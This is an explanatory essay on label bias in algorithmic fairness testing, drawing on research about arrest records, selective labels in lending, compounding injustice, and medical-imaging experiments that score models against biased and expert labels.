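The hospital's data revealed the bias because they included labels other than cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method, AEquity, that identified the least biased of the three labels using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. Finding a better label this way is possible only if the dataset contains one.

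### Arrests as a label for crime

For criminal justice tools, a better label is usually unavailable. An arrest requires both an offence and a police officer who finds out about it, and police patrol some areas more than others. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study compared speeding tickets with mobile phone movements and found that the chance of a ticket for the same amount of speeding varied by neighbourhood.

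Errors of this kind depend on where a person lives, which may well be one of the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that neighbourhood has little influence on crime. The person under heavier policing has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

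The researchers confirmed this in a simulation that included both actual behaviour and arrests. The model that used neighbourhood always predicted arrests better, but when neighbourhood was only weakly linked to behaviour, the model without it predicted behaviour better. They also proved that, when a model's predictions depend linearly on a feature, the feature should be left out if its correlations with the recorded label and the true label have opposite signs after controlling for the other features.

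A developer can calculate the correlation with the recorded label, but needs theory or outside research to estimate the correlation with the true label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined 25,918 real felony cases from a large American county. They had arrest records but no measure of who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about how it related to neighbourhood. A held-out test on arrests would favour the model that includes neighbourhood under every assumption, because the arrest data stay the same.

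### Biased criteria in employment and educational testing

Psychologists faced the same difficulty decades before machine learning. They validate a test by checking how well it predicts a "criterion", such as college grades or a supervisor's rating of job performance, which corresponds to the recorded label. Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019) begins its history with the American researcher T. Anne Cleary, who published a formal definition of test bias in 1968, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had drawn attention to tests used in education and hiring. By her definition, a test is biased against a group if a single prediction line for everyone consistently predicts criterion scores that are too low for members of that group.

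Cleary applied the definition to the SAT, the American college entrance test, using students' grades at three colleges, and found little evidence that the test was biased against black students. Later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades for black students than they received, which by the same definition would be a bias in their favour.

Cleary's check is reliable only if the outcome the test predicts, such as a grade or a supervisor's rating, is measured fairly. Two employees, for example, might both perform at a level of 70 out of 100, one from group A and one from group B, under a supervisor who rates everyone in group B five points too low. If the hiring test also scores group B five points too low, the employee from A has a test score and a rating of 70, and the employee from B has 65 for both. The same line relates scores to ratings perfectly for both employees,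 so the test passes the check. An accurate test would give each of them 70 and predict a rating of 70 for each. Since the employee from B is rated only 65, the accurate test would appear to be biased in favour of group B. Validating tests against prejudiced ratings therefore favours tests that reproduce the prejudice over accurate ones.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that the discussion of fairness had assumed a relevant, reliable and unbiased criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell apply this objection to the SAT and suggest that the test may be biased, but less so than the college grades it is used to predict. The overprediction of black students' grades fits that explanation, but it would also occur if the grades were accurate and black students did less well at college for reasons the SAT does not measure. Test scores and grades alone cannot show which explanation is right.

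In 1966 Robert Guion, a contemporary of Cleary, defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. He recognised that an employer can observe success only after hiring someone, so the ratings in a validation study provide no direct evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Outcomes known only for the people accepted

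Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels. Courts face them too, since a court can learn whether defendants will return for trial only by releasing them. The missing outcomes do not usually fit Favier and colleagues' model of selection bias, because a bank chooses applicants by their features and cannot see in advance who will repay.

Kallus and Zhou therefore assume instead that, among people of the same group with the same features, those with known outcomes are as likely to repay as the others. This reverses which results a developer can trust. The probability of repayment for a given set of features is the same in the data as in the whole population, so a risk score that is correct for the data is also correct for the population. But the creditworthy people in the data may have unusually high scores for their group, which would make the measured true positive rate wrong.

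Suppose a bank had 100 creditworthy applicants from each of two groups, 50 with high credit scores and 50 with middling ones. It approved everyone with a high score, along with 40 of the middling applicants from group A but only 10 from group B. A new model that accepts only high scores has an actual true positive rate of 50% in both groups. But the bank's repayment records cover only the applicants it approved. On those records, the model accepts 50 of the 90 creditworthy borrowers in A (56%) and 50 of the 60 in B (83%), so it appears to favour group B.

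A developer who trusts this result might equalise the rates by also accepting a random 62.5% of the middling applicants from group A. The rate measured from the records would then be 83% for both groups. Among all creditworthy applicants, the model would accept 81% of those from A and 50% of those from B. The adjustment would create unfairness against group B, which the bank had already treated more harshly.

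Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness and trace it to a "disparate benefit of the doubt" in past decisions. They prove that a model adjusted to have equal true positive rates on the data will disadvantage group B in either of two cases. In the first, because of past decisions, group A's creditworthy people have lower scores in the data than in the population, while group B's have higher scores. In the second, selection raised the scores of both groups, but B's by sufficiently more. In the loan simulation described earlier, the group that was already worse off was disadvantaged at every common true positive rate between 58% and 95% on the training data.

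They also examined New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. Using records of the stops, they trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in each racial group. They then estimated these rates for the city's whole population. The rate stayed at 11% for white people who were not Hispanic, but was 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

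Kallus and Zhou made the estimate by giving more weight to stops of the kinds of people whom police stopped rarely relative to their share of the population. In the bank example, the bank approved one in five middling borrowers from group B, so each approved borrower would count five times, and the model's true positive rate would come out at the correct 50%. The method fails if the bank approved nobody with certain features, or if loan officers relied on something not in the file. The New York estimate also required assuming that stopped and unstopped people of the same race in the same precinct were alike in all other recorded respects. Those records include the officers' reasons for suspicion, so the assumption is strong and the city-wide rates are rough.

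*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that an institution can find no disparity among the people its current policy accepts even if one exists overall. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, is an extreme case. If a lender has outcomes only for the people it accepted, then it accepted every creditworthy person in its data, so the true positive rate is 100% for every group and the measured gap is always zero.

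One remedy is to predict the missing labels and use the predictions in the fairness test. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the error that this introduces. When the aim is to compare the groups' true base rates:

measured gap = true gap + (rejection rate in B × prediction error in B) − (rejection rate in A × prediction error in A)

The prediction error is how much the model overstates the share of creditworthy people among those rejected. Suppose a lender rejects 60% of group B and 20% of group A, and the model understates this share by 10 points in both groups. Multiplying by the rejection rates gives error terms of −6 and −2 points, so the measured gap is off by 4 points even though the predictions are equally wrong for both groups. A lender could therefore reduce the measured gap by changing whom it rejects, without making the groups any more equal.

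The prediction errors cannot be observed directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate limits on them from people accepted under earlier policies, weighted to resemble those rejected now. In partly simulated settings, an algorithm that used these limits was about as fair as one given every true label. Like Kallus and Zhou's weights, the estimates require that earlier policies accepted some people similar to those rejected now.

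### Decisions that produce the next test set

Once an institution acts on a model's predictions, its decisions determine which outcomes enter the next round of records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, police send 60% of patrols to one of them, and arrests are proportional to patrols. That district will produce 60% of the arrests. If a model then allocates patrols in proportion to past arrests, the split will stay at 60 to 40 every year. The model's predictions will match held-out records, including those from after police start using it.

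Kallus and Zhou cite Lum and Isaac's study of this problem in Oakland, California, which found that a system trained on police records of drug crime would perpetuate unequal enforcement. They also cite Ensign and colleagues, who proposed correcting arrest counts for how likely police were to observe crime in each area. In the two-district example, dividing each district's arrests by its patrols would show that their crime rates are equal.

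New records correct wrongful acceptances more readily than wrongful rejections. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that a qualified person whom a firm rejects never gets the chance to prove the decision wrong, while an unqualified person whom it accepts soon does. If past assessors underrated group B and overrated group A, later results will tend to expose the mistakes in A's favour and leave those against B uncorrected.

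Accepting a few people at random, including some whom the model would reject, breaks this pattern by revealing outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that decision-makers with selective labels need some such randomness to avoid making the bias worse.

Decisions can also change people. In Valdrighi and colleagues' model, a lender's decision affects an applicant's later finances, and so their ability to repay the next loan. A group that a bank has refused for years may as a result actually repay at a lower rate, and the records of that rate may be accurate.

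## When the data are accurate but the world they record is unjust

"Biased data" can mean that someone mismeasured a capacity, as when a sexist manager gives women worse reviews than men who do equally good work. It can also mean that the measurement is accurate but injustice caused the capacity to develop unequally. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of governments that unjustly underfund schools in poor neighbourhoods. Some children then leave school less prepared for college or work, and accurate data on their attainment will reflect that.

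Both problems can affect the same records. In 2020 the pandemic prevented English students from sitting their A-level exams, so the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to predict their grades. According to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, the algorithm relied on each school's past results and gave strong students at weak schools lower marks than they deserved. That was mismeasurement, and after a public outcry officials raised marks to match teachers' predictions. The change did not address the unequal access to good teaching and tutoring that had held some schools back.

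If the women's capacity was measured wrongly, better labels would reveal the error, because a fair manager would rate the women as highly as the men. But if the capacity itself developed unequally in women and men, better labels will only confirm the gap.

### A lender with accurate records

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. Employers have long discriminated against group B, so only 400 of its applicants have savings, compared with 800 in group A. In both groups, 90% of applicants with savings would repay a loan and 50% of those without savings would. That makes 820 people in group A who would repay and 660 in group B. Without the discrimination, group B would have had as many savers as group A and the same repayment rate of 82%. Suppose also that the lender has correct repayment outcomes for every applicant, including those it would normally reject.

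A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would approve 82% of group A and 66% of group B, and it would satisfy equalized odds. The copying model in the hiring example also satisfied equalized odds, but only because its mistakes didn't show up in the records, whereas the perfect model makes no mistakes. The objection to held-out testing depends on the observed distribution being different from the target distribution. If the target is the applicants as they are now, the two distributions are the same here, and the objection fails.

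A critic can revive the objection only by arguing that the applicants as they are now are the wrong standard. This argument requires the moral premise that if injustice lowered a group's capacity, a fair decision-maker should judge its members by the capacity they would have had without the injustice. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, distinguish the outcome in the data, such as an arrest, from the "moral ground truth", whatever feature of people justifies treating them unequally. They take no position on whether that feature is effort, need, contribution or something else. Equalized odds compares people who have the same outcome in the data, so it may not be fair in their sense if that outcome is not what should determine how people are treated.

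Applied without limits, the premise would require the lender to approve 820 people in group B, 160 more than would repay. A lender with perfect predictions would know that all 160 of these extra borrowers would default. Wachter and colleagues are sympathetic to measures that compare approval rates, but they warn that blindly enforcing equal rates in lending could bankrupt more people in the disadvantaged group and worsen inequality.

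The premise is easier to accept when predictions are imperfect. Suppose the lender knows only whether applicants have savings, scores them 0.9 if they do and 0.5 if they don't, and approves only those who score 0.9. It then approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. To raise group B's rate to 80%, it would have to approve another 400 people without savings. About 200 of them would default, but about 200 would repay, and the original rule would have denied them loans.

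Some of the unfairness in this version does not depend on the moral premise. Disadvantaged people who would repay often lack the features that would show it. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the example, 45% of the creditworthy applicants in group B have no savings (300 of 660), compared with 12% in group A (100 of 820). Rejecting them is an ordinary prediction error, and a test of equalized odds on the accurate records would detect the disparity, because the true positive rate is 88% for group A and 55% for group B.

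### Capacity now, at birth or after a fair start

Judging people by their "true" capacity also requires deciding what that means. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe three philosophies a college might follow when admitting students. It could look for high achievement and intelligence at the time of admission. It could look for the potential applicants were born with, regardless of how their upbringing has shaped it. Or it could act as a social equaliser and judge applicants by the abilities they would have if their class backgrounds had been equal.

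Suppose 1,000 applicants come from rich families and 1,000 from poor ones, and 500 in each group were born with the potential to do well at the college. Good schools brought all 500 in the rich group up to the required standard, but bad schools brought up only 300 in the poor group. Average schools would have brought up 400 in each group, and anyone who reaches the standard at a worse school would also reach it at a better one. The entrance exam is accurate, and the college's model admits exactly the 500 rich and 300 poor applicants who meet the standard.

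| Capacity that counts | Capable applicants, rich | Capable applicants, poor | True positive rate, rich | True positive rate, poor | False positive rate, rich | False positive rate, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reached at admission | 500 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Potential at birth | 500 | 500 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard reached after average schooling for all | 400 | 400 | 100% | 75% | 16.7% | 0% |

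The model makes the same decisions in every row. A held-out test would give only the figures in the top row, and a college that cares about achievement at admission could accept them. A college that wants innate potential would object that the model misses 40% of the poor applicants who have it. The social equaliser would object that the model misses a quarter of the capable poor applicants and admits 100 rich applicants who met the standard only because they went to better schools.

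The example assumes that the groups have equal potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college looking for innate potential may or may not share this assumption. A college that cares about achievement at admission might suspect that gaps in exam scores come from culturally loaded questions, which would again be mismeasurement. Only the college acting as a social equaliser has an aim that requires it to treat the groups as equal.

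Each definition of capacity has a problem. Nobody can measure an applicant's potential at birth, and it is unclear what a quality such as diligence would mean in a newborn. Capacity after a fair start depends on what counts as fair. If a fair start means good schools for everyone instead of average ones, 500 applicants in each group would have met the standard, and the 100 rich applicants would no longer be false positives. Achievement at admission is the easiest to measure, but it gives rich applicants credit for their better schooling.

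The purpose of the decision can help settle which capacity matters. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who traces such disagreements to different views about when in a person's life society should equalize opportunity, and after what point people should be responsible for their own choices. A college that will teach its students for several years has some reason to overlook a gap caused by bad schools, but a hospital hiring a surgeon has much less reason to do so because its patients need the skill now.

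### Measures that a perfect copy always passes

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure bias preserving if a model that reproduces every label in the data without error always satisfies it, and bias transforming if such a model can fail it. Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving, while statistical parity is bias transforming. They count 13 of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review as bias preserving, although two of these qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

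The classification does not depend on whether the labels are correct. The lender's perfect model and the hiring model that reproduced the assessors' mistakes both satisfy equalized odds and fail statistical parity. Neither result shows whether mismeasurement or past injustice produced the gap between groups.

A bias-transforming measure does not necessarily remove the effects of injustice. Conditional statistical parity, for example, requires equal approval rates only among people who share a chosen characteristic. If that characteristic is having savings, the lender's simple model passes, because in both groups it approves everyone with savings and nobody without. It still approves twice as large a share of group A as of group B, because the discrimination left a smaller share of group B with savings. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may choose conditions that suit themselves,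 and want developers to publish their choice along with summary statistics so that others can challenge it.

Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming measures because they read European Union law as aiming to level the playing field, not just to prevent new discrimination. Under that law, an institution must justify a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Using equalized odds means accepting the labels as sufficient justification without anyone having to argue for them. A lender might still have a good argument, since Wachter and colleagues describe lending only to people who can repay as a legitimate interest that can also protect applicants.

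### Compounding injustice

The lender in the example did not discriminate against anyone in the job market, so it may ask why that discrimination should affect its decisions. Hellman answers that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by acting on the fact that a person suffered it, or on its direct effects, in a way that makes the harm worse or more lasting. For example, victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices life insurance accurately will charge them more, adding a financial loss to the harm of the abuse.

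Hellman also imagines a borrower, Darnell, whose income is low because employers discriminated against him for being black. His lender knows that judging applicants by income hurts black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment. The algorithm selects credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit, the stress of discrimination can harm health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new predictors may therefore carry the same injustice into the lender's decision. Making the model more accurate would not help, because the predictions are not wrong.

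This reason must be weighed against others. Hellman thinks it is strong enough that insurers should not charge abuse victims more, but recognises that an insurer acting alone could lose customers to its rivals. The law may therefore have to bind all insurers, and she cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the reason may change the decision only for applicants just below the cut-off. That would support some extra loans to group B, but not necessarily the 400 needed to equalise approval rates.

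A lender rarely knows what caused a gap between groups. Hellman argues that it should act on the best evidence it has, and give the reason not to compound injustice more weight the more likely it is that injustice caused the gap. It is harder to explain why injustice should matter more than bad luck. Hellman describes a prisoner, Brett, whose father and brother are in prison. If that family history predicts reoffending, it could count against him at a parole hearing, even if his upbringing was a misfortune rather than an injustice. She is open to the view that we should avoid compounding misfortune too. But then a lender would have a similar reason to help anyone whose savings are low through no fault of their own, and the history of discrimination would matter less to the argument.

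Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, puts more weight on consequences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, banks should care whether their tools perpetuate a social hierarchy that follows lines such as race, because that pattern does harm. On this view, the lender has a reason to approve more people in group B only if the loans would weaken the pattern, and loans that end in default could strengthen it.

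### The case for scores that reflect real differences

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a prediction can be fair even when the society behind it is not. He considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups could be necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. In his main example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

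Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The algorithm predicts heads for coins labelled above 0.5, which is 60% of room A and 50% of room B. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, the base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the true positive rate is 90% in room A and 60% in room B, and the false positive rates are 30% and 40%. The algorithm violates ten of the eleven fairness criteria Hedden considers, all except calibration, but it treats nobody worse because of their room. Hedden concludes that those ten cannot be necessary for fairness.

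Hedden extends the argument to people whose features result from injustice. If those people were assigned to the two rooms at random, an algorithm with calibrated scores would still not be unfair to anyone because of their room. But the rooms did not cause anyone's disadvantage, whereas in the lending example many applicants in group B have no savings because they belong to that group. Hedden grants that race and gender differ from rooms in this way, and replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. That is correct, but a criterion that is unnecessary for random rooms might still be necessary for groups with a history of oppression. Another paper, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that some of the rejected criteria might be necessary for some of the most widely used decision systems.

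Hedden defends calibration because without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. But Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration does not give a score the same meaning for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups.

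Hu's example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, which stands for an 80% chance of the outcome. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, so among people with a score of 8, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome. But only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women with that score have it. We cannot tell from calibration by race which of these figures to use for Emily. Checking more groups can improve the scores but cannot remove the problem, because if a model is imperfect, one can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

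The lender could face the same problem. Suppose 300 of group B's 600 applicants without savings have always paid their rent on time, and 70% of them would repay, compared with 30% of the other 300. The score of 0.5 is then right for the 600 as a whole but too low for the first 300 and too high for the others. Hu argues that other statistical criteria face the same difficulty, so this is not a reason to prefer equalized odds or statistical parity. It also doesn't settle whether a lender should disregard differences caused by injustice.

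The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a less demanding criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the groups' average scores to mirror their base rates. The lender's scores average 0.82 in group A and 0.66 in group B, the same as the true repayment rates, so they pass, whatever caused the gap. They would still pass if the lender shuffled them at random within each group, which would make them useless for choosing between applicants. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

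Eva's argument rests on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is in fact riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport security as a counterexample, since all passengers put their bags through the scanner even though some pose more risk than others, and people regard this as fair. But a scan is a minor inconvenience for a passenger, while a loan that a borrower cannot repay may do lasting damage.

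Hedden suggests that it may be better to address injustice outside the algorithm, for example through reparations, taxes or different cut-offs for different groups, but he accepts that there can be good reason to change a fair algorithm when such measures are not feasible. His position is therefore closer to Hellman's than it first appears, because he mainly defends the prediction, while she questions the decision. The lender could keep 0.5 as its estimate for an applicant without savings and still approve some of these applicants, or offer them smaller loans, because discrimination is the reason they have no savings. A held-out test on accurate records can confirm that estimate, but it cannot establish whether the lender should make the loan.

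## Experiments that score the same models against biased and better labels

Several teams of researchers have measured how much a fairness test can mislead when it uses records that mismeasure people. They calculate a fairness measure for the same predictions against two sets of labels for the same cases, one more trustworthy than the other, and compare the results. Only the labels change, so any difference comes from them. The table for the hiring example had this design, with each model scored against both the assessors' records and the truth.

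Researchers know the true labels only in invented examples, so elsewhere they need a substitute. Some use expert labels for cases that a program has also labelled. Others start with labels they trust and introduce errors into a copy.

### Breast scans with two outlines of each tumour

Much of the direct evidence comes from medical imaging, where expert labels are expensive and many datasets contain machine-made ones. The task is usually segmentation, in which a model marks the part of a scan that shows, say, a tumour. The label is another outline of the same tumour. The Dice score measures how well the two overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

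Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area inside the model's outline + area inside the label's outline)

If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used a collection of breast MRI scans with two outlines of each tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from a segmentation program. The program's outlines matched the experts' closely, with a Dice score above 0.8, only about 70% as often for patients aged 40 or under as for those aged 55 or over. The researchers trained their own model on 349 patients from each of three age groups and scored it against both sets of outlines.

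| Labels used for scoring | Mean Dice, 40 and under | Mean Dice, 55 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's outlines | 0.6941 | 0.7500 | 0.0559 |
| Experts' outlines | 0.7304 | 0.7703 | 0.0399 |

Scoring the model against the program's labels instead of the experts' overstates the age gap by 40%. It lowers the model's score by 0.036 for younger patients and 0.020 for older ones. The model's score falls when its outlines differ from poor ones, and the program's outlines are poorer for younger patients.

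The 40% is a rough figure because each gap has a standard error of about 0.017, judging by the published standard deviations, although scoring the same scans against both sets of labels removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. The gap was statistically significant with either set of labels, so the overall verdict stayed the same. In this experiment the biased labels exaggerated an age disparity, whereas Parikh and colleagues warn that biased labels could hide such disparities.

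Training on the program's outlines did more harm. When the researchers scored a second model, trained on those outlines, against the experts, its gap was 0.0661, which is 66% wider than the first model's.

### Neck scans and a change in statistical significance

In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) applied the design to models that outline the vertebrae and the discs between them in MRI scans of the neck. About 40% of the scans in their dataset have expert labels. The dataset's creators trained a program on those and used it to label the rest, so no scan has both kinds of label. Juni and colleagues therefore trained their own model on expert labels only and used it to label 76 test scans it had not seen. They then audited a model trained on a mixture of expert and machine labels, scoring its outlines of the same 76 scans once against the expert labels and once against the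 new machine labels.

The audited model's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against the machine labels. The researchers ran 63 statistical tests for differences by sex, race and age. None was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the machine labels. All 11 concerned age, and they came from different ways of grouping patients by age and of scoring the outlines, so they amount to one finding.

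On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap in median score between the best and worst age groups was 2.7 points with the expert labels and only 0.6 with the machine labels. But the standard deviation of the scores within each age group also fell, from 5.8 points to 1.4. A significance test compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, so a very small difference can be significant if there is little variation.

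Juni and colleagues attribute the fall in variation to how the machine labels were produced. The labelling model had learned from some of the same expert outlines as the audited model, so the two made similar mistakes. A score against the machine labels therefore measures how alike the two models are, and it counts their shared mistakes as correct.

This explanation needs refining, because on these figures the gap did not grow relative to the variation. The gap shrank by a factor of 4.5 and the standard deviation by a factor of about 4. But the test for age uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Its statistic rose from 7.0 to 11.4, which means the age groups overlapped less in the ranking. Removing random disagreement between model and label could reduce that overlap even as all the differences shrank.

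The machine labels created a significant age difference on one measure, but they made the model look fairer on another, which counts an outline as a success if its Dice score is above 0.8. With the expert labels, the age group with the lowest success rate had 95% of the highest group's rate. With the machine labels, every outline succeeded, so the rates were equal.

The researchers think the age trend is real, because it runs in the same direction with both sets of labels and fits the wear that ageing causes in the neck. They also consider it too small to matter to patients. The test against expert labels could easily miss a moderate gap, because it used only 76 scans, about 20 of them from black patients.

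### How the error changes direction

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* reports experiments in which the researchers controlled the amount of label error. One used 30,000 pictures of faces. The researchers kept the original outlines for men, shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, and trained a model on these labels. They then scored the model against both the altered and the original outlines. Another experiment used microscope images of cells with two sets of outlines, drawn by people who were told to make them either detailed or coarser. The coarser outlines were about 4% larger. The researchers tinted some of the images to create an artificial group and gave a share of that group the coarser outlines.

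The score is intersection over union, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. The gaps between the groups are in percentage points.

| Images | Share of the affected group with altered outlines | Gap against altered labels | Gap against original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Faces | 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Cells | 25% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cells | 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
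| Cells | 100% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A developer with only the altered labels for the faces would think that the model had become slightly fairer between the first row and the second, although the true gap had tripled. The likely reason is that the model learned the error. When half of the women's outlines were still correct, it drew women's faces at close to full size and scored lower wherever the label was too small. Once three quarters of the labels were too small, it drew small outlines too, which were closer to most of the altered labels but further from the original ones. The cell images show the same reversal. The test overstates the gap at low levels of error and understates it when every label in the group is coarse.

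Developers therefore cannot correct a biased test by subtracting a fixed amount. The test on breast scans overstated the age gap by 40%, the machine labels for the neck scans cut it by more than three quarters, and the test on face images erred in both directions within one experiment. The direction of the error depends both on which group has the worse labels and on how far the model has learned to imitate those labels.

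### Cut-offs chosen with biased labels

Developers also use held-back records to make decisions about a model, such as how high a score should count as positive. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, measured the consequences on about 192,000 mammograms. Their model predicted whether breast tissue was dense. They grouped patients by the maker of the scanning machine, which the model could identify perfectly from the images. For one maker at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense.

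They then chose the cut-off that gave a false positive rate of 10% on a validation set, a separate group of records used for such choices. When the errors were in the labels of images from Hologic machines, which had produced 89% of all images, the result depended heavily on the validation labels. The model found 89.8% of the dense cases among Hologic images when the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% when they contained the same errors as the training set.

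The model was identical in both cases, but the biased validation set counted a false positive whenever the model correctly rated a mislabelled image as dense. Keeping the apparent false positive rate at 10% meant raising the cut-off so far that the actual rate for Hologic images was 1.2%. The stricter cut-off lowered the results for the other two makers' images by about ten points each and widened the gap between Hologic and the others from about 4 points to more than 30.

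Correct validation labels helped much less when the errors affected a small group. Fujifilm machines produced 2.7% of the images. When the labels on those images were faulty, the model found 72.8% of the dense cases among them with a cut-off chosen from biased labels and 75.0% with one chosen from correct labels. A model that had learned from correct labels throughout found 92.3%. Most of the shortfall came from training, and a single cut-off for everyone could not correct it.

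### Language models as the source of labels

Language models can now label text, as segmentation programs label scans. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark for disability bias in language models, uses one model to grade other models' answers from 1 to 10. The paper compared several possible graders with human raters and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.86. It chose a grader with a correlation of 0.84, which it regards as a reliable way to measure fairness.

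A correlation across all answers only weakly supports that conclusion. If a grader marked every answer about disabled people half a point too low, the overall ranking of answers might hardly change, but the measured disparity would be wrong by half a point, which could be as large as the disparity itself.

Checks that separate errors by group have mostly found small differences. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four tasks and found no consistent bias towards any gender, race or level of education. The models' probability of agreeing with any one group was between 0.46 and 0.55. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests for differences in a language model's error rate between groups of annotators, and none was significant after correcting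 for the number of tests. In the dataset with the largest gap, however, the model disagreed with black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time.

These groups are the people making judgements, not the people a model judges, so the figures concern whose opinions the labels reflect. If a developer tested a classifier against that language model's labels, the classifier would be marked wrong more often for agreeing with black evaluators than for agreeing with other evaluators.

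A more direct experiment would score one set of predictions against a language model's labels and against people's labels, then compare the disparities. The neck scans suggest also checking whether the labeling model shares the tested model's mistakes, which may happen if both learned from much of the same text. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that either is right.

### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

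Biased labels can also make a fairer model look worse. Fairness research often reports that models become less accurate as they become fairer, and the hiring example shows how scoring against biased labels can produce this result. Replacing the copying model with the one that predicts the truth closes a 20-point gap in acceptance rates. Accuracy falls by 10 points when measured against the assessors' records but rises by 10 points when measured against the truth.

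*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises researchers who accept that labels are biased when designing a fair model but treat the same labels as correct when measuring its accuracy. It argues that if the labels contain past unfairness, the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is between fairness and unfairness, "which is tautological".

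Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated data based on the COMPAS records. They generated true labels that did not depend on group, and then a biased version of those labels. They trained a series of models on the biased labels, each with a different emphasis on statistical parity. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the true labels.

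Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem circular, since they assumed that the groups were equal and then found that treating them equally improved accuracy. They reply that the assumption makes the result possible but does not guarantee it, because a model that guesses at random also satisfies statistical parity without being accurate. They add that their conclusion may not apply where the groups do differ. NeurIPS accepted their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), more for its ideas than its evidence. According to the meta-review, the reviewers found the experimental validation lacking.

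The assumption that groups are equal matters a great deal when the fairness measure is statistical parity, because even a perfect predictor violates parity if the true base rates differ. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarises earlier work by Menon and Williamson, which showed that a model can maximise both accuracy and fairness only if the label is independent of group.

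Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that ideal distributions always exist on which a model can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even if the same model shows a trade-off on the available data. A trade-off found on possibly biased data therefore need not exist in the world, though the proof doesn't show that the world matches one of the ideal distributions.

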